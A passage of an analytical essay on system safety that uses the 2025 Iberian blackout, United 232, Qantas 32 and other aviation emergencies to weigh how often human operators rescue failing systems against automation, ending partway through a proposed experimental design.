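In the hotter batch example, nothing has broken. Dulac and colleagues describe a real accident of this kind, the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which the legs and the software both worked as specified. As the spacecraft descended, its legs unfolded and produced a false signal. The software treated this signal as a landing and shut off the engines too early.

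The analysis also shows that the controller has no information about temperature. A designer can add a temperature sensor and a rule that starts the second pump when the tank gets too warm, which handles the valve and the meter failing together even if nobody has considered that combination. An analyst using STPA may still leave the technician out of the drawing, or fail to notice that the new sensor shares a power supply with the flow meter.

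### Organisations with few accidents

Other researchers challenged Perrow by studying what they called *high-reliability organisations*, which seemed to run complex, tightly coupled systems with very few accidents. Their cases included aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. They credited the low accident rates to a shared commitment to safety, freedom for people on the spot to act, learning from near misses, and plenty of redundancy. If they were right, well-organised people can manage systems that Perrow thought unmanageable.

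Dulac and colleagues object that these systems were neither very complex nor tightly coupled. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the airspace into separate sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. An aircraft carrier in peacetime can delay landings or send planes elsewhere. The high-reliability researchers themselves wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing".

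Engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the space shuttle's fuel tank during launch, but they still did not fully understand why. NASA had granted more than 3,000 waivers that let the shuttle fly with unresolved problems.

It is easier to let people act on the spot in some systems than in others. Any sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop a landing, but that decision is simple and errs on the side of safety. In other systems, local initiative can create a dangerous combination instead of preventing one. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster, the people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour, the cargo and the timetable each made decisions without knowing how those decisions would affect the others.

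This criticism is persuasive for aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Dulac and colleagues say less about electricity grids, where a disturbance can spread across a country in seconds. The high-reliability studies are weak evidence that people can handle novel combinations of failures, because they were mostly done in systems where such combinations were rare.

### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to find out why. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) attributes the blackout to a combination of factors.

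The blackout began with rising voltage. Voltage depends on *reactive power*, which moves back and forth between pieces of equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that produces reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Transmission lines produce reactive power when lightly loaded and absorb it when heavily loaded.

Half an hour before the blackout, power began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators used the standard response to such oscillations, and it worked. They reconnected ten high-voltage lines and reduced exports to France (Bialek, 2026, *Iberian blackout*). Both measures raised the voltage by leaving the lines more lightly loaded. Because the voltage had dipped during the oscillations, operators also switched off some reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. That raised the voltage further, though it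 was still within limits at 12:32.

Then large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts. Under Spanish rules, these plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage. As their output fell, they absorbed less, and the voltage rose. Protective equipment disconnected other plants because of the high voltage, and the loss of their absorption raised the voltage further. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* puts the total loss at more than 2.5 gigawatts in about 78 seconds, roughly the output of two or three nuclear reactors.

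The loss of generation made the grid's frequency fall, so an automatic system cut off customers to restore the balance. The system worked as designed, but it was designed with power shortages in mind. Disconnecting customers further reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage again. The whole peninsula lost power less than 90 seconds after the voltage began to climb.

Engineers knew about many of the ingredients:

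- Spain had long required wind and solar plants to be capable of controlling voltage, but had not used that capability. The grid operator planned to start in late 2025, according to EPRI's *Blackout of the Iberian Peninsula* (2025), a summary by an American research institute.
- High voltage had already disconnected more than a gigawatt of Spanish generation in July 2021, when the peninsula separated from the European grid.
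- Spain allowed its main grid to reach 435 kilovolts, although some plants only had to stay connected up to that same level.
- The panel found root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-eastern Europe.

Other contributing factors were hidden. Some plants had protection settings that disconnected them earlier than the rules allowed. Small rooftop solar systems also switched themselves off, and grid operators had almost no way to observe them. Even after the investigation, nobody could explain why some small wind and solar plants had disconnected or cut their output.

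The way these things reinforced one another was new. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), no earlier blackout in continental Europe had involved a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, argued that the circumstances had gone far beyond the "N-1" criterion, which requires a grid to survive the loss of any one element. That description is reasonable but not much of a defence, because a check that removes one element at a time has the same weakness as failure-mode analysis. Red Eléctrica also has an interest in the answer, since the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against it in April 2026 over alleged "very serious" infringements.

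### Warnings that look clear afterwards

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. Control-room recordings from before the 2025 blackout are a good example. In Catalan News' *Audio recordings reveal warning signs months before 2025 blackout* (2026), staff describe a "very strong oscillation" on 31 January 2025. On 7 April, operators warned that problems with inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, could lead to a "tipping point".

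The April warning and the January event both involved different problems from the one that caused the blackout. The warning was about low inertia, but UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. The January event involved a sudden drop in voltage, not the rise seen in the blackout.

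A warning sign is also useful only if it doesn't appear too often on ordinary days. Suppose that sharp voltage swings occur on 50 days a year and a blackout follows on one of them. An investigator looking back will see the swings as a clear warning, but for an operator who sees them that morning, the chance of a blackout is only 1 in 50.

Rouco, Echavarren and Lobato (2026), in *The prologue of the Iberian Peninsula blackout on 28th April 2025*, argue that there were signs of voltage instability during the preceding week. They found that looking at the voltage over time was not enough to detect it, and they propose alarms based on measures such as how quickly the voltage changes. These alarms might have helped, but the researchers designed them after learning what kind of failure to look for, so a fair test would need future data.

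Official criteria would not have given much warning either. The legal blog gruizlegal (2026) reproduces the panel's assessment that none of the earlier oscillations met the European criteria for a grid incident. Even the high voltage during the collapse lasted only 16 seconds, too short to count as a voltage violation.

The software studies have a similar problem. Yuan and colleagues found that the systems had logged every triggering event in 84% of the failures. But even when the researchers reproduced failures with as little activity as possible, the median log contained 824 messages. Picking out the two or three that matter is much easier for someone who already knows what went wrong.

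Still, Spain could have made the blackout much less likely without predicting it. Portugal already required its wind and solar plants to help control voltage, and Bialek notes that the country had no voltage problems until Spain's collapse brought its grid down. The panel's simulations also indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power control could have stopped the cascade. Spain already had some of the equipment, but at 12:32 about 42% of its shunt reactor capacity was disconnected, and operators had to switch it on by hand.

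## What do people do when no procedure fits?

During the Iberian blackout, operators had less than 90 seconds between the first climb in voltage and the loss of the whole grid, so they had almost no chance to work anything out. People dealing with other system failures sometimes get much longer. Aviation has some of the best records of how they use the time, because airliners record both the controls and the pilots' conversation.

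### Skill, rule and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, who had reviewed the 29 nuclear accidents of the early 1960s, divided operators' behaviour into three levels. Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) applied these levels to airline pilots in *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

At the *skill-based* level, people act from long practice with little conscious thought. A pilot flying by hand in clear weather does this, and often can't say afterwards which cues mattered. At the *rule-based* level, people recognise a known problem and apply a stored "if this happens, do that" rule, which may come from a checklist, a training exercise or a colleague. When no rule fits, people work at the *knowledge-based* level. They have to set a goal, use their understanding of the system to think of possible plans, and test those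 plans by trying them out or imagining the results.

In the cooling plant, an operator uses skill when nudging a valve to keep the flow steady and a rule when following the instructions for a power cut. Neither is enough when the tank heats up while the flow meter reads normal. The operator then has to reason that either the reaction is producing more heat than usual or less water is flowing than the meter shows. Starting the second pump would be a good test, because a working meter should show the flow rising. If the reading doesn't move, the meter is probably stuck. The test is also safe, because extra water helps cool the tank in either case.

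This kind of reasoning takes effort and depends on an accurate *mental model*, an understanding of how the parts of the system affect one another. Experts can often avoid it by recognising something familiar, which the psychologist Gary Klein described in his theory of *recognition-primed decisions*. In Sarter and colleagues' summary, an expert first compares the situation with past cases. If one matches, the expert takes an action that worked before, without listing options. If none matches, the expert has to build a response, partly through *mental simulation* (imagining a plan step by step to see where it would go wrong). Experts also notice a detail that doesn't fit more quickly than novices do, and they can base a new plan on a partly similar case.

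When people match a new failure to a familiar one, it can be hard to notice that the match is wrong. At Three Mile Island, operators thought the pipe beyond the relief valve was hot because of a small leak they already knew about, when in fact the valve was stuck open.

Most adaptation is much less dramatic. *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues, 2019) describes it as part of everyday flying, and Sarter and colleagues cite a finding that only 12% of flights fully follow the path and heights of the published arrival route. Pilots also invent small fixes. In one simulated rudder failure, some pilots kept the required 40 pounds of force on the rudder by jamming a foot under the pedal. But slowing down for traffic or changing runway is familiar work, not a response to a new combination of failures.

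### United 232: steering with the engines

On 19 July 1989, a United Airlines DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet with 296 people aboard when the fan disk of its tail engine broke apart. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990), the pilots needed hydraulic pressure to move the control surfaces on the wings and tail. The aeroplane had three hydraulic systems, each powered by a different engine, and any one was enough to fly and land. The designers had routed the pipes separately to protect them from damage. But fragments from the engine cut the pipes of two systems in the tail, and the third system's pumps were attached to the engine that failed. In this common-cause failure, one event disabled all three systems, and about a minute later no control surface was moving under power.

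The manufacturer, the FAA and the airline had considered the loss of all three hydraulic systems, but thought it so unlikely that they saw no need for a procedure. Japan Air Lines Flight 123 had already crashed in 1985 after losing all its hydraulic systems. The closest exercise the United pilots had practised left one system working.

The crew first ran the checklist for a failed engine, and when the engine's fuel lever jammed, they cut off the fuel with another valve. They also deployed a wind-driven generator to power a backup pump, but the pump was useless because the hydraulic fluid was gone. Meanwhile, the aeroplane had entered a descending right turn that the first officer couldn't stop. The captain, Alfred Haynes, took the controls and got no response either. He then reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings began to level.

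The crew radioed the airline's maintenance centre in San Francisco, but the staff there had no instructions that the pilots didn't already have. About 13 minutes after the failure, Denny Fitch, an off-duty DC-10 instructor travelling as a passenger, came to the cockpit to help. Haynes sent him back to look at the wings and then put him in charge of the throttles.

Fitch turned the aeroplane by giving one engine more thrust than the other, which swung the nose sideways and made the aeroplane bank. The damaged aeroplane kept pulling to the right, so he had to work the two throttles separately, one in each hand. The crew flew towards Sioux City, Iowa, mainly in right turns.

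Controlling the height was harder. The position of the tail surfaces, or *trim*, sets the speed at which an aeroplane's lift balances its weight. If the aeroplane slows below that speed, it sinks and speeds up until it is going too fast, then climbs and slows down again. This cycle, called the *phugoid*, takes about a minute in a large jet, and pilots with working controls suppress it so easily that they don't notice it. The United pilots had to add thrust when the nose dropped and reduce it when the nose rose. A change in thrust could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect, so they had to anticipate each movement. They learned the timing by feel.

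They reached the runway 44 minutes after the engine failed. They had no way to change the trim, so they couldn't slow down as pilots normally do for landing. Over the last 20 seconds they averaged 215 knots and were sinking at 1,620 feet a minute. At about 100 feet, the nose dipped and the right wing dropped. At that rate of descent they had about four seconds left, far too little for a change in thrust to help. The right wing tip hit the ground, and the aeroplane broke up and caught fire. The crash killed 112 people, including one who died a month later, and 184 survived.

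The NTSB then arranged simulator trials to find out whether other DC-10 crews could learn to land without hydraulic power. Engineers programmed the simulator to behave like the damaged aeroplane and checked it against the flight recorder data. Airline captains, instructors and test pilots flew the approach using only the two wing engines. They could control speed, direction, descent rate or touchdown point separately, but controlling them all at once was virtually impossible. The NTSB called landing at a chosen point and speed "a highly random event" and concluded that crews could not be trained to do it. It also found that no crew could have landed this aeroplane successfully on a runway, and that the United pilots had "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

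The trials show that finding a way to steer was not enough to land safely. The United crew worked out a method in the air that got them to an airport where rescue crews were waiting. The simulator pilots already knew to use engine thrust, but they still couldn't land reliably because thrust acted too slowly and gave them too little control over pitch. More ingenuity would not have removed that limit, but faster and more precise control might have helped. NASA later landed an airliner using a computer to control it with engine thrust alone.

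The trials also show that one crew's successful improvisation can't always become a procedure for other crews. The manufacturer sent other DC-10 operators some advice, but a change to the hydraulic system, which the FAA made compulsory, was probably more useful.

### Qantas 32: which instructions to follow

The crew of Qantas Flight 32 had plenty of procedures, but had to decide which still made sense. On 4 November 2010, their Airbus A380 was climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore, with 469 people aboard, when a turbine disc in one of the left engines burst. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013) traced the failure to an oil pipe whose wall was too thin. The pipe cracked, the leaking oil caught fire, and the fire separated the disc from its shaft. An extract in the FAA's *Quantas32 Findings* (2022)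 adds that the damage exceeded what had been modelled for the aircraft's safety analysis.

The A380's monitoring system, ECAM, displays faults and the steps for dealing with them. Sarter and colleagues count 137 alerts on the display and procedures for more than 50 failures. Elsewhere they mention nearly 60 messages, presumably leaving out alerts that needed no separate action. According to Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response*, the alerts included degraded operation of two other engines and low pressure and fluid in one hydraulic system.

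The aeroplane was still controllable and had ample fuel, so the crew decided to circle near the airport while they assessed the damage. Five pilots were in the cockpit, including two senior captains who were there to carry out checks. NYCAviation reports that the captain flew using an autopilot that still worked. Meanwhile, the others spent about 50 minutes on the ECAM procedures.

They carried out many of these as written, such as shutting down the failed engine and later lowering the landing gear by the emergency method. But they discussed what each procedure would do before starting it, and they were especially careful with fuel. The second officer had gone into the cabin and seen fuel leaking from the left wing. As that wing grew lighter, ECAM displayed a procedure for transferring fuel to it from the right wing. This would restore the balance in an undamaged aircraft, but the crew did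 not carry it out because it could have sent more fuel into a leaking wing.

Another crew had made the opposite choice in 2001. Over the Atlantic, a warning on Air Transat Flight 236 showed that the right wing was short of fuel. Three minutes later the pilots began moving fuel from the left wing, but it escaped through a broken fuel line at the right engine. Both engines eventually stopped, and the crew glided for 19 minutes to an airport in the Azores. The Air Transat pilots may have understood fuel systems as well as the Qantas pilots did, but the Qantas crew had a colleague's report of a leak and much more time to decide.

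The Qantas crew next had to work out whether the runway was long enough. The aircraft was about 50 tons over its maximum landing weight. The damage had reduced the braking and disabled devices on the front of the wings that provide extra lift at low speed. Some of the spoilers, the panels that help slow the aircraft after touchdown, had also failed. Two of the pilots entered all this into the landing-distance software, which couldn't produce an answer.

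The calculation had assumed a wet runway, but the crew knew it was dry. They kept the same method but corrected this assumption, and the software calculated that they could stop with about 100 metres to spare. According to the extract published by the FAA, investigators later found that the software's method was overly conservative and that this could prevent a calculation. The earlier lack of an answer therefore did not mean that the runway was too short.

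For the approach, the captain set the two outer engines to equal thrust and adjusted the speed with the remaining inner engine. An inner engine is closer to the body of the aircraft, so changing its thrust swings the nose less than changing an outer engine's. This mattered because the damage had weakened the controls that bank the aircraft. The autopilot disconnected twice, and the captain flew the last 800 feet of the descent by hand. The aircraft stopped 150 metres from the end of the runway.

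Fuel was still leaking, and the brakes were very hot. Firefighters covered the area with foam. Because emergency slides can cause injuries, the crew decided to let the passengers leave by stairs, and nobody was hurt.

### Adapting a rule and inventing a response

Sarter and colleagues looked for these two kinds of behaviour in 14 accidents that they had selected for their better-than-expected outcomes. They distinguished between adapting an existing rule and inventing a response when no rule was available. Six of the flights show the range:

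| Flight and problem | Adapted a rule | Invented a response |
|---|---|---|
| TACA 110 (1988): both engines stopped in rain and hail | Used the checklist for one failed engine on both | Put the aircraft into a sideslip to lose speed, then landed on a levee |
| United 232 (1989): no hydraulic power | Cut off the fuel with a different valve | Steered with engine thrust |
| SAS 751 (1991): ice destroyed both engines | Pulled the fire-extinguisher handle at once instead of waiting ten seconds | Flew into treetops to slow the descent |
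| Cathay Pacific 780 (2010): contaminated fuel | Stayed high for as long as possible | Restarted an engine by adding fuel very slowly |
| Qantas 32 (2010): engine burst | Refused the fuel transfer and removed the wet-runway assumption | Used one inner engine to control speed |
| Southwest 1380 (2018): engine broke up | Landed with less flap than the checklist specified, and faster | None listed |

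The researchers list at least one invented response for 12 of the 14 crews, but this makes inventions look more common than they were. The category includes photographing a damaged engine and calling the maintenance centre, which are sensible but hardly new. Refusing the fuel transfer on Qantas 32 probably took more understanding than either, yet it is classed as an adaptation rather than an invention. They checked each other's classifications but didn't report how often two people sorting the same actions independently would agree.

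Some of the inventions also relied on earlier preparation. Fitch had learned about the Japan Air Lines crash, wondered whether a pilot could control an aeroplane with the throttles alone, and practised doing so in a simulator. On SAS 751, another captain travelling on the flight came forward and extended the flaps in stages. The airline had no checklist for landing that type of aircraft with both engines out, but he had written his own for an older model. Sarter and colleagues class both responses as knowledge-based behaviour. They could also fit Klein's description of an expert starting from a partly similar case. Haynes's first use of the throttles is better evidence of working out a response on the spot, because Fitch had not yet come to the cockpit.

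The 14 cases are good evidence that people can adapt and sometimes invent, but they also can't show how often a crew's actions make matters worse, because Sarter and colleagues deliberately left the crews' mistakes out of the analysis. For example, the pilots of Aloha Airlines Flight 243 landed the aircraft after part of the cabin roof tore away in 1988, but they had descended at 280 to 290 knots without considering a checklist that called for limiting the speed if the structure might be damaged.

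### Human ability, luck and staffing

The time available strongly affected what the crews could do. The Qantas pilots could spend 50 minutes on procedures before planning their landing. On British Airways Flight 38, which lost thrust on its approach to London in 2008, the first officer noticed the falling speed only about 27 seconds before touchdown. The captain reduced drag by retracting the flaps slightly, which carried the aircraft past an antenna near the runway. This worked, but the crew had no time to find out that ice was restricting the fuel flow.

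Altitude gives pilots time and makes trial and error less dangerous. The United pilots could recover from a badly timed change of thrust at 30,000 feet but not at 100 feet. Pilots also need some working means of control to carry out their ideas. The United crew had two engines, while the Qantas crew had three engines, an autopilot and some of their normal flight controls.

These advantages came from the situation, not from human ability. A machine in the same aircraft would have had the same time, altitude and working controls, though it may or may not have been able to use them.

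The mental model is more clearly a human contribution, though it also depends on good information. Tuninter Flight 1153 lost both engines at about 22,000 feet in 2005. The plane had been fitted with fuel gauges made for a smaller aircraft, and they still showed plenty of fuel when the tanks were empty. Misled by the gauges, the pilots repeatedly tried to restart the engines as they glided for 16 minutes. The plane came down in the sea short of the airport, and 16 of the 39 people aboard died.

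Extra pilots helped in half of the 14 cases. On four flights (United 232, SAS 751, American Airlines 1400 and United 1175), the helper was a pilot who happened to be travelling on the aircraft. On Air France Flight 066, the helper was a resting crew member, who was aboard because of staffing rather than luck. On Qantas 32, the second officer was part of the regular crew, but the two checking captains were aboard because of the checks.

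Sarter and colleagues take these cases as evidence that even two pilots may not always be enough. That's plausible, because the extra pilots did specific jobs, such as running checklists and inspecting damage. But the proportion of rescues with an extra pilot can't by itself show how much they improved the odds. Finding one in half of the rescues would suggest a large benefit if only one in ten similar flights carried an extra pilot, but no benefit if half of them did. A fair comparison would also need to include flights that ended badly.

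Other favourable circumstances did not depend on anyone's reasoning. United 232 reached Sioux City in clear weather, over flat land, just as emergency services were changing shifts, so about twice the usual staff were available. Members of the National Guard were also on duty at the airport. Haynes named luck as the first factor in the outcome, ahead of communication, preparation, execution and cooperation.

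The remaining human contribution is narrower but still important. The Qantas pilots understood what the fuel procedure was for and could tell that it no longer served its purpose. Fitch applied what he had learned from another airline's accident to a different aircraft. The crews also changed their goals as their options narrowed. The TACA pilots, for example, gave up on reaching an airport and looked for somewhere they could survive a landing. Walking to the cabin to look at a wing was just as useful, but mainly for information that a well-placed camera might have provided.

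These abilities also depend on training and experience. The NTSB thought the cooperation on United 232 showed the value of the airline's decade of training in how cockpit crews work together. Sarter and colleagues suspected that military flying had helped some of the pilots stay calm, but wanted more cases before drawing a conclusion. Werfelman (2023) reports a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed. This is a reason to be cautious about judging ordinary crews by the best performances, although a slower reaction doesn't necessarily mean worse reasoning. Airlines have to rely on whoever is on duty and can't count on having a passenger like Fitch.

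## How often do people rescue a failing system?

A few impressive flights can't show how often an ordinary crew would succeed. To calculate a success rate, we need to know how often people saved a failing system and how often they had the chance to. Aviation has good records of accidents but much poorer records of rescues, so people debating the question rely on two other figures. Human error plays a part in up to 80% of airline accidents, and pilots manage malfunctions on about 20% of normal flights.

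### Two percentages and a ratio

The 80% figure is rough. Holbrook and Null (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Focusing on Human Error*, took it from earlier publications, including a magazine article about naval aviation. AIN's *The New Era of Aviation Safety* (2021) attributes it to a Boeing study, while FAA slides list pilot error as a primary factor in 66% to 75% of accidents. In all these figures, most accidents involve a human mistake, though it is usually not the only cause.

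Removing pilots wouldn't necessarily make flying safer, because pilots prevent accidents as well as contribute to them. Holbrook and colleagues describe how Uber, planning a network of air taxis, noted that pilot error was a leading cause of deaths and concluded that full automation would be safest. That conclusion doesn't follow, because it leaves out the accidents pilots prevent. Suppose that for every ten accidents that happen, pilots contribute to eight and prevent a hundred others. Removing them would avoid at most eight accidents, and the hundred others would happen unless the new automation could prevent them too.

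Jon Holbrook and his colleagues at NASA tried to put a number on the successes. They explained the calculation in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article in the magazine of a pilots' union, and called it a thought exercise. From 2007 to 2016, the world's airline jets made about 629,000 safe flights for each flight that ended in an accident. If pilots managed a malfunction on 20% of the safe flights, and human error contributed to 80% of the accidents, then the number of interventions for each accident involving human error is

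629,000 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 157,250

Holbrook and Null arrange the same figures in a table. Scaled to ten accidents, it looks like this:

| | No accident | Accident |
|---|---|---|
| Human action linked to the outcome | 1,258,000 | 8 |
| No human action linked to the outcome | 5,032,000 | 2 |

The table supports the paper's main point, that safety researchers study the eight flights closely and mostly ignore the 1,258,000. The paper also mentions the "paradox of prevention," which is that when people prevent an accident, it looks as though nothing happened.

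But the ratio is a poor measure of how good pilots are. If engineers halved the accident rate by building more reliable engines, the ratio would double to 314,500 without pilots doing anything differently. The ratio also depends on which problems count. Observers recorded bad weather on almost 60% of flights, and using that figure instead of 20% would raise the ratio to about 472,000.

### What counted as managing a malfunction

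The 20% comes from the *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), written by a working group of experts from the FAA, the aviation industry and universities. The group used data from 9,155 flights worldwide on which trained observers watched the crew and recorded "threats", such as bad weather, a difficult instruction from air traffic control or an aircraft malfunction.

A malfunction was any problem that the crew detected in the aircraft's systems, engines, flight controls or automation. Items on the *minimum equipment list*, which sets out what may be out of order when an aircraft departs, also counted if they affected how the crew flew. For example, a generator that was out of service at the gate could count if the crew had to plan the flight around it.

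The working group wrote that crews must deal with malfunctions, so it's reasonable to say that pilots managed them. But later descriptions made the finding sound stronger. In 2019 Holbrook and colleagues described malfunctions as "requiring flight crew intervention", and in 2024 the article in ALPA's magazine said that pilots had "intervened to keep flights safe". An observer in the cockpit could see what the pilots did but couldn't tell what would have happened if they had done nothing.

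Most of these interventions are also weak evidence of improvisation. According to the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, pilots regularly manage malfunctions with procedures and checklists written for the purpose. Cases with no checklist, or with several failures that each had a separate checklist, were rare. One involved a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 near Perth in 2005. A software error allowed the flight computers to use readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the aircraft's manuals had no instructions for the upset that followed. The 20% figure doesn't separate novel combinations of failures like this one from known defects or malfunctions handled with a routine checklist.

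Unforeseen combinations of failures may be getting more common. The working group heard concerns that modern cockpit electronics are so closely integrated that manufacturers struggle to test every combination of failures and write a procedure for each.

Another problem is that "human action" means managing a malfunction in the table's column for safe flights, but making a mistake in the column for accidents. Pilots also make mistakes on safe flights. In the observers' data, 37% of errors in using the automation were followed by another error or put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as flying at the wrong height. Crews caught 52% of the errors before either happened. Catching a colleague's mistake makes a flight safer, but it wouldn't be necessary with a machine that didn't make the mistake.

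### How many interventions prevented an accident?

To estimate how many interventions were rescues, we need to know what share, c, of the malfunctions would have ended in an accident without intervention. The number of accidents prevented for each accident involving human error is then 157,250 × c.

| Malfunctions that would have ended in an accident | Accidents prevented per human-error accident |
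|---|---|
| All of them | 157,250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 157 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.6 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16 |

Nobody has measured what share of malfunctions would have caused an accident without pilots, but if it is at least one in 157,250, pilots prevent more accidents than they contribute to. Today's airliners very probably meet that condition, because somebody has to control the aircraft and land it even after a routine engine failure.

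However, this compares a pilot with an empty seat in an aircraft designed for a pilot, when it should compare a pilot with an aircraft designed to fly without a crew. The working group found that the aviation system is designed to rely on pilots to reduce risk, and that regulators sometimes accept less capable equipment for that reason. For example, a crew may check the aircraft's position on a map before take-off instead of having a system that updates it automatically. If pilots were removed, designers would have to add that system, and c would fall.

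Accident data don't show how dangerous the malfunctions were. Investigators identified malfunctions as a factor in 15% of the 26 accidents the working group reviewed, while malfunctions occurred on 20% of normal flights. If those accidents were typical, a flight with a malfunction was no more likely to crash than one without. Perhaps most malfunctions were harmless, or perhaps crews and backup systems handled them well enough to remove the extra danger. The accidents also weren't a random sample, because the working group chose ones that involved controlling the aircraft's path or speed.

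For novel combinations, the calculation also depends on the share of managed malfunctions that involved one, which is unknown. If the share was one in 10,000, and half of those would have ended in an accident without a pilot, then pilots would prevent about eight such accidents for each accident involving human error. That would still be a strong argument for having pilots, but eight is far fewer than 157,000, and both assumptions are guesses.

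### Choosing cases by how they ended

We can't calculate a success rate from the 14 rescues that Sarter and colleagues studied, because the researchers chose only flights that had ended better than expected. They found the cases mainly in an FAA database of lessons from accidents and in the awards that ALPA gives for airmanship. They could have collected the same 14 flights if 20 crews had faced comparable emergencies, a success rate of 70%, or if 200 had, a rate of 7%.

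Sarter and colleagues noticed that many of the pilots were calm, persistent and optimistic, but some crews that crashed may have been too. The extra pilots on half of these flights raise the same problem.

Holbrook and colleagues use a story from the Second World War to argue against learning only from accidents. Military planners wanted to add armour where returning aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that they should protect the places without holes, because aircraft hit there had not come back. The story is an equally good argument against learning only from rescues.

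Combining accidents and rescues doesn't automatically solve the problem, because the success rate still depends on which events are investigated. Besides its 26 accidents, the working group reviewed 20 *major incidents*, which are events that an official board investigated although they did not count as accidents. Malfunctions figured in over half of the major incidents (at least 11) and in about four of the accidents. These counts give a success rate of 11 out of 15 serious malfunctions, or 73%. But the working group noted that boards had opened many of the incident investigations because something had failed unexpectedly, so a different policy on what to investigate would have changed the percentage even if pilots had flown the same way.

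Many rescues leave no official report. The Center for Public Integrity describes accounts of airline "saves" as mostly anecdotal, because an averted crash triggers no public investigation. Holbrook and colleagues found that people were reluctant to report their own successes because they saw adapting to routine problems as part of the job.

Poor responses can go unrecorded too, if the aircraft lands safely anyway. *Emergency and Abnormal Situations* (Burian and Barshi, 2003) reviewed voluntary reports of emergencies and found many complications. It's therefore unclear whether complete records would make pilots look better or worse.

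### Five flights that lost both engines

One improvement is to compare good and bad outcomes of similar emergencies, as Sarter and colleagues did for five flights that lost power from both engines.

| Flight and aircraft | Why both engines lost power | Height | Captain's flying hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACA 110, Boeing 737 | Rain and hail | 16,500 feet | 13,410 | 1 of 45 injured |
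| Air Transat 236, Airbus A330 | Fuel leak | 39,000 and 33,000 feet | 16,800 | 18 of 306 injured |
| SAS 751, MD-81 | Ice | About 3,000 feet | 8,020 | 92 of 129 injured |
| Tuninter 1153, ATR 72 | No fuel, because the gauges were for a smaller aircraft | 23,000 and 22,000 feet | 7,182 | 16 of 39 killed |
| TransAsia 235, ATR 72 | One engine failed and the crew shut down the other | About 1,500 feet | 4,914 | 43 of 58 killed |

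TransAsia Flight 235 took off from Taipei on 4 February 2015. Thirty-seven seconds later, a fault caused an automatic system to *feather* one propeller, turning its blades edge-on to the air so that they produced no thrust. The crew misdiagnosed the problem and shut down the other engine, which was still working. The aircraft descended, struck a taxi and a viaduct with its left wing, and crashed into a river.

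Sarter and colleagues point out that the three crews with better outcomes communicated well among themselves and with air traffic control, and suggest that staying calm also helped. On TransAsia 235, the pilots acted without checking with each other and didn't make a distress call until about a minute before the crash. On Tuninter 1153, the crew had to repeat requests because the controller's English was limited, and one pilot began to pray.

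That may be right, but other factors separate the two groups equally well. The three captains with better outcomes had the most flying hours, and all three flew jets, while both fatal accidents involved the same type of propeller aircraft. With only five flights, a perfect match can easily occur by chance. If two of the five crews communicated poorly and this had no effect on the outcome, there would still be a 1 in 10 chance that theirs were the two fatal flights, since there are ten ways to choose two flights from five.

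The researchers compared seven factors. If each factor had divided the flights three to two, independently and at random, there would be about a 52% chance (1 − 0.9⁷) that at least one matched the outcomes perfectly. The real factors aren't independent and don't all divide the flights three to two, so this is only a rough guide. Hindsight may also have biased judgements about panic or poor communication, because the researchers knew which flights had ended badly.

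Five cases can still disprove simple rules. Height doesn't guarantee that everyone survives. People died on Tuninter 1153, which was higher when its engines stopped than TACA 110, where everyone survived. Losing both engines at low altitude isn't always fatal either, since everyone on SAS 751 survived. TransAsia 235 had a fatal crash even with an observer in the cockpit, so an extra person there doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

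The result of the comparison also depends on when we start counting. Air Transat 236 is one of the 14 rescues, and the glide to the Azores was remarkable flying. But the aviation website Code7700 argues that the crew would have landed with both engines running if they had followed a checklist before transferring fuel. The pilots saved the aircraft if we count from when the engines stopped, but they also helped create the emergency if we count from when the leak began. TransAsia 235 is a clearer case of a crew contributing to its own emergency, because the original fault left them with a working engine. A fair comparison with machines would have to start before anyone responds to the first fault.

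### What a fair test would look like

In a simulator, researchers can count every chance to rescue a failing system, including those that crews miss. Sarter and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bailey, Kramer and colleagues (2017) tested pilots in normal flights and during system failures. They compared three arrangements: two pilots on duty, one on duty while the other rested, and one pilot alone. When something failed, the lone pilots reported a significantly higher workload than the others. In one case, a pilot returning from rest wrongly assumed that a colleague had finished a checklist. Other experiments found that lone pilots took longer to start the right checklist.

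These experiments compared crews of different sizes, not people with machines. To test whether people handle novel combinations better, researchers could give the same set of faults to four groups:

1. **Nobody.** The aircraft's ordinary automation continues without any help. This shows which faults would have ended in an accident anyway, and so provides the missing value of c.
2. **People.** An ordinary crew flies with the ordinary automation.
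3. **A machine.** The system is one designed to fly without a crew, including any fallback state.
4. **People and the machine together.**

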